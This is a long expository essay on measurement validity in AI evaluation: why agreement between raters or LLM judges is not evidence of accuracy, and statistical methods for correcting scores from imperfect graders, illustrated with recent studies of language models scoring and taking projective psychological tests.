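Suppose two clinicians judge from drawings whether people are suspicious. Both look for unusual eyes, which appear in half of the drawings and have nothing to do with suspiciousness. Each clinician follows this cue 95% of the time and goes against it 5% of the time, and their lapses are independent. They give the same answer when both follow the cue or both go against it:

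agreement = (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

Each clinician says "suspicious" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5:

κ = (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81

That is higher than the 0.78 that the DSM-5 field trials found for major neurocognitive disorder, but these ratings give no information about who is suspicious. If 200 people out of 1,000 are suspicious, each clinician will apply the label to about 100 of them and to about 400 of the other 800, so everyone has a 50% chance of getting it, suspicious or not. An AI system that identified the trait perfectly would match either clinician only half the time.

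Adding raters would increase agreement without improving the labels, because pooling their judgments removes most individual lapses but keeps the error they share. The majority view of three such clinicians would follow the cue about 99.3% of the time, and two panels of three would agree with a kappa of about 0.97.

Good raters can produce exactly the same figures. Two clinicians who each judged the trait itself correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would also agree on 90.5% of cases. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only if there is some reason, beyond the agreement figure itself, to think that the raters do not share their errors.

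Language models may well share errors, since they learn from much of the same text. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three models, without access to each other's output, to sort students' survey answers into categories. They assigned identical codes to 445 of 756 answers (58.9%), and the researchers accepted those codes directly. The paper warns that agreement between models establishes the reliability of the coding, "not its validity against human judgment". Any mistake that all three models made would have gone straight into the results. The consequences here would have been small, because the researchers used the codes only for charts.

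### Language models as scorers

Scoring a projective test is slow, and researchers have begun to give the work to language models. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, Pimentel and Meyer (2026) tested a model on a single Rorschach code, Morbid Content. A scorer applies it when an answer describes something damaged, such as a butterfly with a broken wing, or unhappy, such as a sad dog. Pimentel does research at R-PAS, and Meyer belongs to the company that sells the R-PAS manual.

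Their workflow makes two model calls for each answer. The first puts the answer into a standard format, and the second gives a reason and then decides whether the code applies. Each answer gets a new session, so a mistake on one cannot affect the next. Pimentel and Meyer developed the instructions on 60 answers, half of which trained assessors had judged morbid. They tried nine models and chose GPT-4.1 Mini, which agreed with the assessors slightly less than GPT-4.1 did but cost 80% less. When the model and the assessors disagreed, they looked for the cause and revised the instructions. With early versions, for instance, the model applied the code to any mention of fire, even if nothing in the answer was damaged.

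They then froze the instructions and ran the model three times on 2,176 new answers from the Rorschach records of 84 patients. Its agreement with the original assessors on individual answers had a kappa of 0.72 to 0.74. The model flagged about 80% of the answers that the assessors had coded as morbid, and about 70% of the answers it flagged were ones they had coded as morbid. Its accuracy was about 95%, but a program that never applied the code would have scored about 91%.

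Human scorers do better than the model on individual answers, with kappas in earlier research of 0.90 for experienced scorers and 0.81 for students. The gap disappeared when Pimentel and Meyer counted the morbid answers in each protocol, which is the number clinicians interpret, evidently because many of the disagreements on single answers cancelled out. The intraclass correlation between the model's totals and the assessors' was 0.94 to 0.95, about as high as between two human scorers.

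These results are good evidence that the model can apply the coding rules, but not that people who give many morbid answers are gloomy or depressed, which a clinician would want to infer. A model could learn to reproduce any Rorschach score, including the old Depression Index, and its scores would then be only as valid as the human ones. Pimentel and Meyer similarly note that if a model and a human produced identical codes, a validity study would give identical results for both.

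They also compared the codes with five scales of distress from the MMPI-2. The correlations averaged 0.61 for the assessors' codes and 0.66 for the model's, whereas Rorschach scores typically correlate with self-report at about 0.08. These high correlations come from an unusual sample. Of 362 patients who had taken both tests, the study used 84 who had approached the two in a similar style, a group in which the researchers already knew the correlation was strong. This was reasonable for checking that the model's codes preserved a known pattern. Better evidence for the code itself comes from the 2013 meta-analyses, where Morbid Content correlated at 0.29 with external criteria.

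The Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale (SCORS-G) rates a story from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, such as its emotional tone, its treatment of aggression and the self-esteem it expresses. Human raters train for 8 to 12 weeks to use it. In *From Llama to language*, Dauphin and Siefert (2025) had ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2 rate 58 narratives that master raters had already scored. When the prompt only named the dimension and the direction of the scale, the average of the two chatbots' ratings had an overall intraclass correlation of 0.48 with the master raters' scores. When the prompt included detailed rules that the researchers had drawn from the training manual, the correlation rose to 0.77.

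The gain varied greatly between dimensions. For emotional tone, agreement was already 0.87 with the bare request, presumably because the models and the experts interpret ordinary emotional language similarly. For social causality, which concerns how coherently a story presents its events, agreement rose from 0.13 to 0.75. Most of the agreement on that dimension therefore came from the manual's rules, and a student who learned the same rules would also agree with the experts, whether or not the rules captured anything important about the storyteller. The psychologists had used ten of the 58 narratives as practice material while refining the rules, so the results may slightly overstate agreement. Dauphin and Siefert did not compare the ratings with anything outside the scoring system, such as a diagnosis or later behaviour.

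### Language models as test takers

Some researchers have gone further and given projective tests to the models themselves, mostly as an alternative to questionnaires. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenPT* that the standard questionnaires are probably in the models' training data, and that models tend to give socially desirable answers. An ambiguous picture has no obviously desirable answer, so it might avoid both problems. Psychologists once hoped that inkblots would get past people's defences in the same way.

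Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had another reason for using pictures in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*. A model's answers to a written questionnaire may reflect the wording of the items more than any stable characteristic. They showed seven TAT cards to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that accept images as well as text. For each card, each model wrote three stories under each of three versions of the instructions, making 63 stories per model. Experts could not practically rate 945 stories, so other models rated them with SCORS-G.

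Dzega and colleagues chose these raters by searching for the group of models that agreed most with one another. They assumed that each rating was a noisy estimate of a true score, so more accurate raters would agree more. This assumption works if the raters' errors are independent, but the two clinicians who both looked at the eyes would have passed this test easily.

In addition to checking agreement, the researchers compared the four selected models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) with trained human raters on 90 stories from the scoring guidelines. The models' ratings differed from the human ratings by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.68. Dzega and colleagues call this "highly consistent", though "moderately consistent" would be fairer. The four models were also among the 15 test takers, so they rated their own stories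 along with everyone else's.

The test takers' stories scored highest, at 6.2 to 6.4 on average, for social causality, complex characters and a coherent sense of self. They scored lowest, at 4.9 to 5.5, for the handling of aggression, self-esteem and moral concern. Newer and larger models usually scored higher overall, and GPT-5 scored highest. Dzega and colleagues suggest that training makes models avoid hostile content, but acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish avoidance from a real limitation.

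The scores may also mostly reflect skill at writing stories. Larger models write richer and more coherent narratives, as the paper notes, and two of the three highest-scoring dimensions correlate with intelligence in people. Testing this would require a criterion outside the stories, such as how each model responds to hostile users. The study had none, so its conclusion that the models fail to perceive and regulate aggression goes well beyond its evidence.

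In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave the ten Rorschach cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Existing evaluations mostly use direct questions, and they wanted to know how models handle ambiguity, which matters if people turn to chatbots for emotional support. GPT-4o responded to the standard question, but the other two gave usable answers only when the researchers told them to respond as a human test-taker.

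The models gave between 10 and 20 answers each, which the researchers jointly coded using Exner's categories. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mostly described the whole blot, while 16 of Gemini's 20 answers described part of it. Human movement appeared in 7 of GPT-4o's 15 answers and in only one of Gemini's. Each model took the test once, so these differences might not appear in a second session. The training data may have included the cards and their usual interpretations, and GPT-4o's output mentioned prior knowledge of the test.

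Csigó and Cserey also asked Claude 3.7 to count and interpret the answers. It miscounted GPT-4o's answers and gave no total for Gemini's, though newer models might count better. It described the answers as harmonious and well regulated. When Csigó and Cserey read the same answers as if patients had given them, they saw signs of paranoia and of fantasies about power. They called some of Claude's interpretations biased, but they had no human comparison group or outside criterion, so they could not establish that their own reading was any better. In their conclusion, they attribute the answers mainly to training data, formatting conventions and safety policies, and warn against treating them as evidence of an "inner world".

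GenPT is the most elaborate of the three projects and the only one that checked its diagnoses of the test takers against a criterion. Wang and colleagues first tested whether models recognized the classic materials. When they asked GPT-4o directly, 79% of its responses showed a strong sign of recognition. They therefore generated new pictures and inkblots and had psychologists and art experts review them. In each assessment, one model plays a character and responds to pictures, inkblots and unfinished sentences. A second model scores the responses and makes a diagnosis from the scores. Wang and colleagues tried three small models for the second role.

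The criterion was a label attached to each character: a personality profile from an online database for 15 fictional characters, and levels of depression and suicidal thinking, each on a four-point scale, for 15 simulated counselling clients. A correct diagnosis therefore means that GenPT recovered something about a character the researchers had described in the prompt. This is a sensible way to check whether a model stays in character, but it is not evidence about the model's own traits.

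Questionnaires matched 37% of the labels for the "Big Five" personality traits, compared with 24% to 33% for the three versions of GenPT. On depression, GenPT matched 20% to 40% of the labels and the questionnaire matched 13%. On suicidal thinking, GenPT matched 7% to 40% and the questionnaire 20%. Wang and colleagues see an advantage for projective testing in the mental-health results. But with 15 characters, 40% is six correct answers and 13% is two. Random guessing among four levels would get six or more right about 15% of the time, so the difference may well be luck.

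Wang and colleagues also tested for socially desirable answers by telling the models that they were in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. Among the answers that changed on the suicide questionnaire, 71% in the interview and 88% in the counselling session moved in the healthier direction. GenPT's diagnoses showed no such consistent pattern across its three versions, which Wang and colleagues count in its favour. But random diagnoses would also show no consistent pattern, and GenPT's diagnoses of depression and suicidal thinking before and after the change of setting agreed no better than chance (kappas from −0.42 to 0.05). Wang and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the small number of diagnoses, but with so few diagnoses they cannot rule out bias either.

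In a final test, the simulated clients had a supportive counselling conversation before being assessed, which should have lowered their depression ratings. The questionnaire ratings changed by only 0.08 of a level on average. GenPT's ratings changed by 0.80 when Qwen3-8B made the diagnoses, but by 0.07 with Intern-S1-mini and not at all with Phi-4-mini. All three models interpreted the same responses, so whether the clients appeared to have improved depended on the model used.

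## How wrong reference answers distort a measured score

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can calculate how much those mistakes change a model's score. The calculation is simple if the grader treats every model alike. It gets harder if a model makes the same mistakes as the grader, and harder still if nobody can check any of the answers.

### The score an imperfect grader reports

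Suppose a model answers a large set of questions and gets a share θ of them right. A grader accepts right answers at a rate s and wrong answers at a rate α. The measured score, r, is made up of the right answers that the grader accepts and the wrong answers that slip through:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) uses this equation for both human graders and AI judges. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (α = 0.2), a model with a true accuracy of 0.8 scores (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.9 scores 0.83. Both scores are too low, and the 10-point gap between the models has shrunk to 7 points because the grader's errors multiply every gap by s − α, which is 0.7 here.

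The same grader overstates the accuracy of weak models. A model that is right half the time scores 0.55. At a true accuracy of about 0.67, the grader wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, so the score matches the true accuracy. A developer who improved a model's true accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 would see its measured score rise only from 0.55 to 0.83.

Rearranging the equation recovers the true accuracy:

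θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

For the first model, that gives (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.8. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The correction requires s and α, which an evaluator cannot work out from the score alone. A grader with s = 0.8 and α = 0.4 would also produce a score of 0.76, but for a model with a true accuracy of 0.9. An evaluator who has one fallible label per answer, and no other information about the grader, cannot tell these two cases apart.

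Dividing by s − α also magnifies uncertainty. If the measured score could be off by 2 points, the corrected score could be off by about 3 points when s − α is 0.7, and by 20 points when it is 0.1. Grading more answers makes r more precise, but the precision of s and α depends on how many answers someone has verified.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. Estimating Sonnet 5's error rates would have taken about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample of GPT-5.5's answers. Using a judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even assuming the judge's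 verdicts were free and unlimited. On a companion test with images, it saved labels in no pairings.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose the grader above accepts 20% of model A's wrong answers but 40% of model B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently. A is right 80% of the time and scores 76%. B is right 75% of the time and scores 77.5%. If the evaluator corrects both scores with A's error rates, A's score becomes 80% and B's becomes 82%. The raw scores already ranked the models in the wrong order, and the correction widens B's lead.

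Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where a correction with shared error rates put two models in the wrong order with high confidence. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − α was only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B but 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model fixes this, but it requires more of the human labels that the judge was meant to replace.

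### When label errors reverse a ranking

Random label errors usually distort scores more than rankings. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents a classic result for labels with two possible values. If a random process flips each label with the same probability, below 50%, the expected gaps between models' scores shrink but the models' order stays the same. With 10% of labels flipped, a right answer matches its label 90% of the time and a wrong answer matches 10% of the time, so s = 0.9 and α = 0.1. A model that is right 95% of the time then scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The smaller gap takes more questions to detect, but with enough of them the better model scores higher.

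This no longer holds if a model makes the same mistakes as the labels. With two possible answers, a model loses a point whenever exactly one of the two, model or label, is wrong:

score = 1 − (label error rate + model error rate − 2 × rate of shared errors)

The table applies this to five models when 10% of the labels are wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Share of label errors it repeats | Score |
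|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Errs independently | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Errs independently | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Shares some label errors | 90% | 30% | 86% |
| Copies every label error | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The model that copies every label error scores higher than a model that is never wrong. Copying only some of the errors can also give a model an unfair advantage. A model that is right 90% of the time ties with the 95% model if it repeats 30% of the label errors, and scores higher if it repeats more.

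The correction formula can't repair this ranking. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it gives the perfect copier an accuracy of 112.5%, an impossible value that would alert the evaluator to a problem. The error is harder to notice for the model that repeats 30% of the label errors. The formula turns its score of 86% into a believable 95%, the same as for the model that really is right 95% of the time. The scores don't distinguish the two models, and a larger test with the same kind of label errors would only make the evaluator more confident that they are tied.

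### Correcting results when some labels can be checked

Projects often check reference labels by having two people label a sample and sending their disagreements to an expert reviewer, or adjudicator. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements will never find the errors that both people made.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a method for using such a process properly, called partially adjudicated design-based supervised learning. A classifier labels every item, ordinary human coders also label a random sample, and a random part of that sample receives an adjudicated label as well. The aim is to analyse all the items as though each had an adjudicated label.

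In the first step, a statistical model learns from the adjudicated items to predict the adjudicator's label from the coders' labels, the automated label and other facts about the item. It makes a prediction for every item in the human-labeled sample. If an adjudicator has seen the item, the method then adds a correction:

corrected value = prediction + (adjudicated label − prediction) / probability of adjudication

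An item that an adjudicator would label 1 might have a model prediction of 0.6 and a 25% chance of adjudication. Its corrected value is then 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.25 = 2.2 if the adjudicator sees it and 0.6 if not. Although 2.2 is not a possible label, the average over the two possibilities is (0.25 × 2.2) + (0.75 × 0.6) = 1, which matches the adjudicator's label. The average would still be 1 if the prediction were poor, though the individual values would vary more. The second step repeats the procedure, using these corrected values to correct predictions for the whole dataset.

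The method relies on four assumptions. The first two are that the researchers choose items for human labeling at random with known probabilities, and that they choose items for adjudication the same way. They may give disagreements a higher chance of adjudication, but every human-labeled item must have some chance, including those on which the coders agreed. The third is that the adjudicated labels are correct. The fourth is easy to meet, since the coders' labels can be biased and their mistakes can be related.

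Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated datasets of 50,000 items. They estimated how strongly the true label depended on one characteristic of the items; the true coefficient was 1. Treating the coders' majority label as correct gave estimates that were far too low, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Majority voting did not help because both coders tended to mislabel the same hard items. Labels can distort such a relationship badly and still give an accurate overall share of positive items. A single coder's labels gave that share to within one percentage point on average, presumably because false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled.

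Analyzing only the adjudicated items already gave an unbiased estimate, so the new method's benefit is greater precision. The method reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) by 17% in an easy scenario, 10% in a realistic one, and about 1% in a hard one, where the coders' labels added almost no information. On real Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks, the reduction was about 15%, although the "true" labels there were a statistical consensus of other crowdworkers.

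These gains are useful but modest, and they depend on the adjudicators being right. When Chew and Williams introduced adjudicator errors on about 5% of items, in a pattern related to the characteristic under study, the estimated coefficient fell to about 0.87, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. Senior psychologists who had all learned Machover's drawing signs would have adjudicated confidently, and the method would have efficiently reproduced their view of the patients, whether or not it was correct.

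### Estimating accuracy when no labels can be checked

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating both the true labels and each rater's error rates from the ratings alone, which is useful when there is no trusted adjudicator. Researchers now apply it to AI judges. The method assumes that every item has a true label that nobody observes. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. When the only labels are right and wrong, the matrix contains s, α and their complements.

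Neither the labels nor the matrices are known, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and use them to estimate each rater's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the results stop changing.

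Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a label is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the observed rating if that label were true. Suppose half of all answers are right. Rater A accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A accepts an answer that B and C reject. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is wrong. The answer therefore has a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8 of being right, even though the majority rejected it. In the next round, it counts as 0.8 of a right answer and 0.2 of a wrong one.

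It may seem odd that ratings alone can reveal who is accurate. The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Consider raters who are equally accurate on right and wrong answers and whose mistakes are independent. If two of them have accuracies p and q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, where a is A's accuracy. So A is right 90% of the time, and the same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

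The equations have a second solution, in which the three raters are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses between such mirror-image solutions by taking the one that agrees better with the majority vote. Two raters give only one agreement figure for two unknown accuracies, so the evaluator needs other information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the output of two language models in this way and used 400 human-labeled examples to set the starting values.

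The method also assumes that true labels fall into distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026), which presents a newer method for combining AI judges, points out that this assumption is wrong if quality varies along a continuous scale. The most important assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. Without it, multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is not valid.

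### When agreement passes for accuracy

This assumption fails for the clinicians who judged suspiciousness from unusual eyes. Any two of them agreed on 90.5% of patients, although their ratings of suspiciousness were no better than guesses. With three such clinicians, the left-hand side of each equation above is (2 × 0.905) − 1 = 0.81. Solving (2a − 1)² = 0.81 then gives an accuracy of 95% for each clinician, which is their accuracy at identifying unusual eyes rather than at judging suspiciousness.

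A fourth clinician who recognized suspicious people perfectly would match each of the others only half the time. The method would therefore estimate this clinician's accuracy at 50% and, when combining the ratings, ignore the only person who was right. More patients would not help, because the agreement figures are already exact.

AI judges are seldom this uniform, but their errors overlap a good deal. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If judges with the same error rates had made their errors independently, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

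Kohli summarized the overlap as an effective number of votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, unless the new judges made different mistakes. Choosing judges from different companies did not ensure this, since the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly increased the overlap in their mistakes.

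Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the nine judges were also worth only about two independent votes on a set of comparisons with fixed answers.

The Dawid–Skene method did little to help. Like any formula for combining votes, it cannot supply information that none of the judges has. It was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Kohli's simulation predicted about 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the majority vote, with 89.5% compared with 88.7%.

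### Ranking models without answers

An evaluator may only want to know which model is best, which is an easier question. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows when judges' scores can answer it without reference labels. If a judge marks answers as right or wrong, has the same error rates for every model, and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, then the model with the higher score is the better model. This follows from the formula for r, which rises with θ whenever s is greater than α. Equal error rates are the hardest condition to meet, and they did not hold for the biology answers in Fiedler's study.

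With three or more grades, knowing that a judge has the same error rates for both models is generally not enough to tell which model is better. Suppose the judge rates 20% of model A's answers poor (1 point), 60% fair (2 points) and 20% good (3 points). For model B, the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%. If the judge is perfect, B is better, with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. But if the judge rates a quarter of all truly fair answers as poor and makes no other mistakes, A is better, with a true average of 2.20 against 2.17. The observed grades are the same either way, so collecting more of them can't settle which model is better. Vossler and colleagues suggest trying a range of assumptions about the judge and reporting how much the ranking depends on them.

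*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses judges who compare two answers at a time. It estimates a quality score for each model together with a sensitivity for each judge. When one model's quality score is a point higher than another's, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 prefers the better model 88% of the time, while a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. The method therefore gives less weight to the verdicts of insensitive judges. The resulting rankings matched human preferences better than rankings that treated all judges equally.

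The sensitivity figure measures how closely a judge follows the ranking the method has learned, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading it as objective correctness. If most judges favored longer answers, the quality score would partly measure length, and the judge with the strongest length bias could receive the greatest weight.

Such methods can work well when the judges mostly know the answers. In *CoEval* (2026), judges from several model families graded three models on science questions without seeing the answer key. The panel ranked the models correctly and estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. But the questions had short, settled answers, so the result is weak evidence for how well the method works on tasks where the judges might share a misconception.

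### Detecting faulty judges without answers

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30% of answers, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more of the answers. This holds whether or not their errors are independent.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm on this logic. The evaluator sets a minimum standard, and a program checks whether any possible set of true labels would allow all the judges to meet it. If none would, at least one judge falls below the standard, though the alarm cannot identify which.

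Corrada-Emmanuel's own example seems to be mistaken. GPT-4 and a group of human researchers each graded 25 comparisons between answers A and B, and Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two graders could not both be right more than half the time on every type of verdict. But if A was truly better in 4 comparisons and B in 16, with 5 ties, the published verdicts are compatible with both graders being at least 60% accurate on all three types. The general logic is sound, but this kind of alarm may trigger only when graders disagree a lot. It also doesn't trigger when all the judges share a mistake, as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges.

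de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tests a single judge by repeated challenge. The judge labels an item and must produce a similar item that deserves the same label. A second program then picks one of two checks at random to see whether the new item meets the same criteria as the original. Under de Wynter's assumptions, a judge that is bluffing gets through each round with a probability of 1 in 4, and so through three rounds with a probability of 1 in 64. The criteria come from a rubric that the user supplies, and the guarantee applies only to that rubric. If the rubric said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, a judge who had learned the rule could pass every round.

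Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how judges' errors are related, verdicts alone are compatible with any share of right answers from 0% to 100%. For example, three judges might all accept the same 70% of answers and reject the rest. They could be perfect, in which case 70% of the answers are right. But the verdicts fit equally well if 20% or 95% of the answers are right and the judges are all responding to something unrelated, such as a confident tone. Adding judges or questions does not narrow the range, and neither does assuming that judges are at least as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

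Outside information, even if rough, narrows the range of possible accuracies. In the earlier example, a grader accepted 76% of a model's answers, and the model's true accuracy was 80%. If a separate check showed that this grader accepts at least 85% of right answers and at most 25% of wrong ones, the model's accuracy could be no higher than 0.76 / 0.85, or 89%, and no lower than (0.76 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 68%. These bounds hold whether or not judges err independently, but someone still has to verify enough right and wrong answers to establish the 85% and 25% limits.

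## Items with more than one defensible answer

Some items have more than one defensible answer, but most methods for correcting a score assume that every item has one right answer, even if nobody knows what it is. Suppose ten people judge whether the comment "Nice work, genius" is toxic, and six say no and four say yes. If the evaluator uses the majority view as the reference label, the four count as mistaken, and so does any AI system that agrees with them. Yet both answers are defensible, because the comment could be teasing between friends or an insult from a stranger, and the raters weren't told who was speaking.

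An item with more than one defensible answer is a case of rating indeterminacy. Many researchers now use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects different reasonable readings, and they try to preserve that disagreement instead of averaging the labels.

### Why careful raters disagree

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, separates ambiguity from vagueness. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, as with "Nice work, genius". It is vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Raters can also have different values, so two people who know who made a joke and why may still disagree about how offensive a joke must be to count as toxic.

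An evaluator can often reduce ambiguity by showing raters the whole conversation, and vagueness by writing a better definition. A strict definition, such as one that counts every insult as toxic, can also make raters with different values give the same answer. Their ratings then measure how well they apply the evaluator's standard, which may be what the evaluator wants, but no longer reveal their own views.

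### Telling interpretation from error

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) extends classical test theory to human labeling. It divides the variation in labels into four parts, each of which produces a different pattern when several people rate the same items more than once.

| Source | Pattern in repeated ratings |
|---|---|
| Difficult or ambiguous item | Most raters waver or go wrong on this item |
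| A rater's general tendency | One rater is stricter, or misses sarcasm, on many items |
| Momentary slip | A rater gives a different answer the next time |
| Difference of interpretation | Raters repeat their own answers and stand by them |

If each person rates an item only once, an evaluator can't tell a mistake from a considered view. Chew and colleagues therefore used a dataset in which four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same people did a blinded review of all the labels and reasons and decided which were valid.

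The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used the ratings themselves to identify ambiguous items. A more informative result is that when people had departed from the consensus, the odds that they later rejected their own label were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

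Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one truth or several. They model how often reviewers approve a label and estimate how much of the variation comes from the item, the reviewer, the person who wrote the label, and the pairing of writer and reviewer. If items account for nearly all the variation, the task probably has one truth and some hard cases. If certain pairs consistently approve each other's reasoning, they may share an interpretation that others do not.

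In this dataset, the estimated variance was 1.16 for reviewers, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth, which seems too strong. The reviewer variance mostly reflects how readily different people approve labels, and the item variance was almost as large. Pairings, the most direct sign of shared interpretations, account for only about a tenth of the total variance. In four of the 16 pairings, people reviewed their own labels, which they may have found more convincing. A mixture of hard items and differing interpretations fits the figures better.

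Even if raters split clearly into camps, that would not prove that each camp's view is defensible. Chew and colleagues point out that raters may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as counting the words two sentences share, and that experts may form one camp and novices another. The clinicians who associated unusual eyes with suspiciousness would look like a coherent camp on this test, because they would repeat their ratings, approve one another's reasons, and disagree consistently with colleagues who ignored the eyes.

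### Forced choice and response sets

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which a rater must pick exactly one option. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that forced choice can lead evaluators to choose the wrong AI judge. They recommend asking raters for response sets instead, marking every option that seems reasonable.

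Suppose an evaluator asks 100 people from each of two populations whether a comment is toxic.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40 | 40 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 60 | 30 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 30 |
| Choose "toxic" when forced | 40 | 40 |
| Include "toxic" in their response set | 40 | 70 |

The 30 people in population B who accept both answers choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, perhaps because they dislike accusing anyone without good reason. The forced choices are therefore identical in the two populations, and recruiting more raters would not reveal the difference. But the difference matters to a website that removes any comment at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic. It should remove this comment if its users are like population B and keep it if they are like population A.

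Now suppose the website serves population B and is choosing between two AI judges. An evaluator can estimate the spread of a judge's answers by asking it the same question many times. Judge 1 never accepts both answers, and calls the comment toxic 40% of the time. Judge 2 gives the same response sets as population B but picks "toxic" whenever it accepts both answers, so it calls the comment toxic 70% of the time under forced choice. The website should choose Judge 2, because Judge 1 would leave the comment up. Comparing forced choices would favor Judge 1, since it matches the human forced choices perfectly and Judge 2 looks far too strict.

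Guerdan and colleagues describe the process behind a forced choice as a product of three terms:

observed choices = F × E × θ

θ lists the share of raters who would hold each response set if nobody made mistakes, so it includes real differences of interpretation. E is a table of how often rater error turns one response set into another. F is a table of how often people with a given response set pick each option when they must choose only one.

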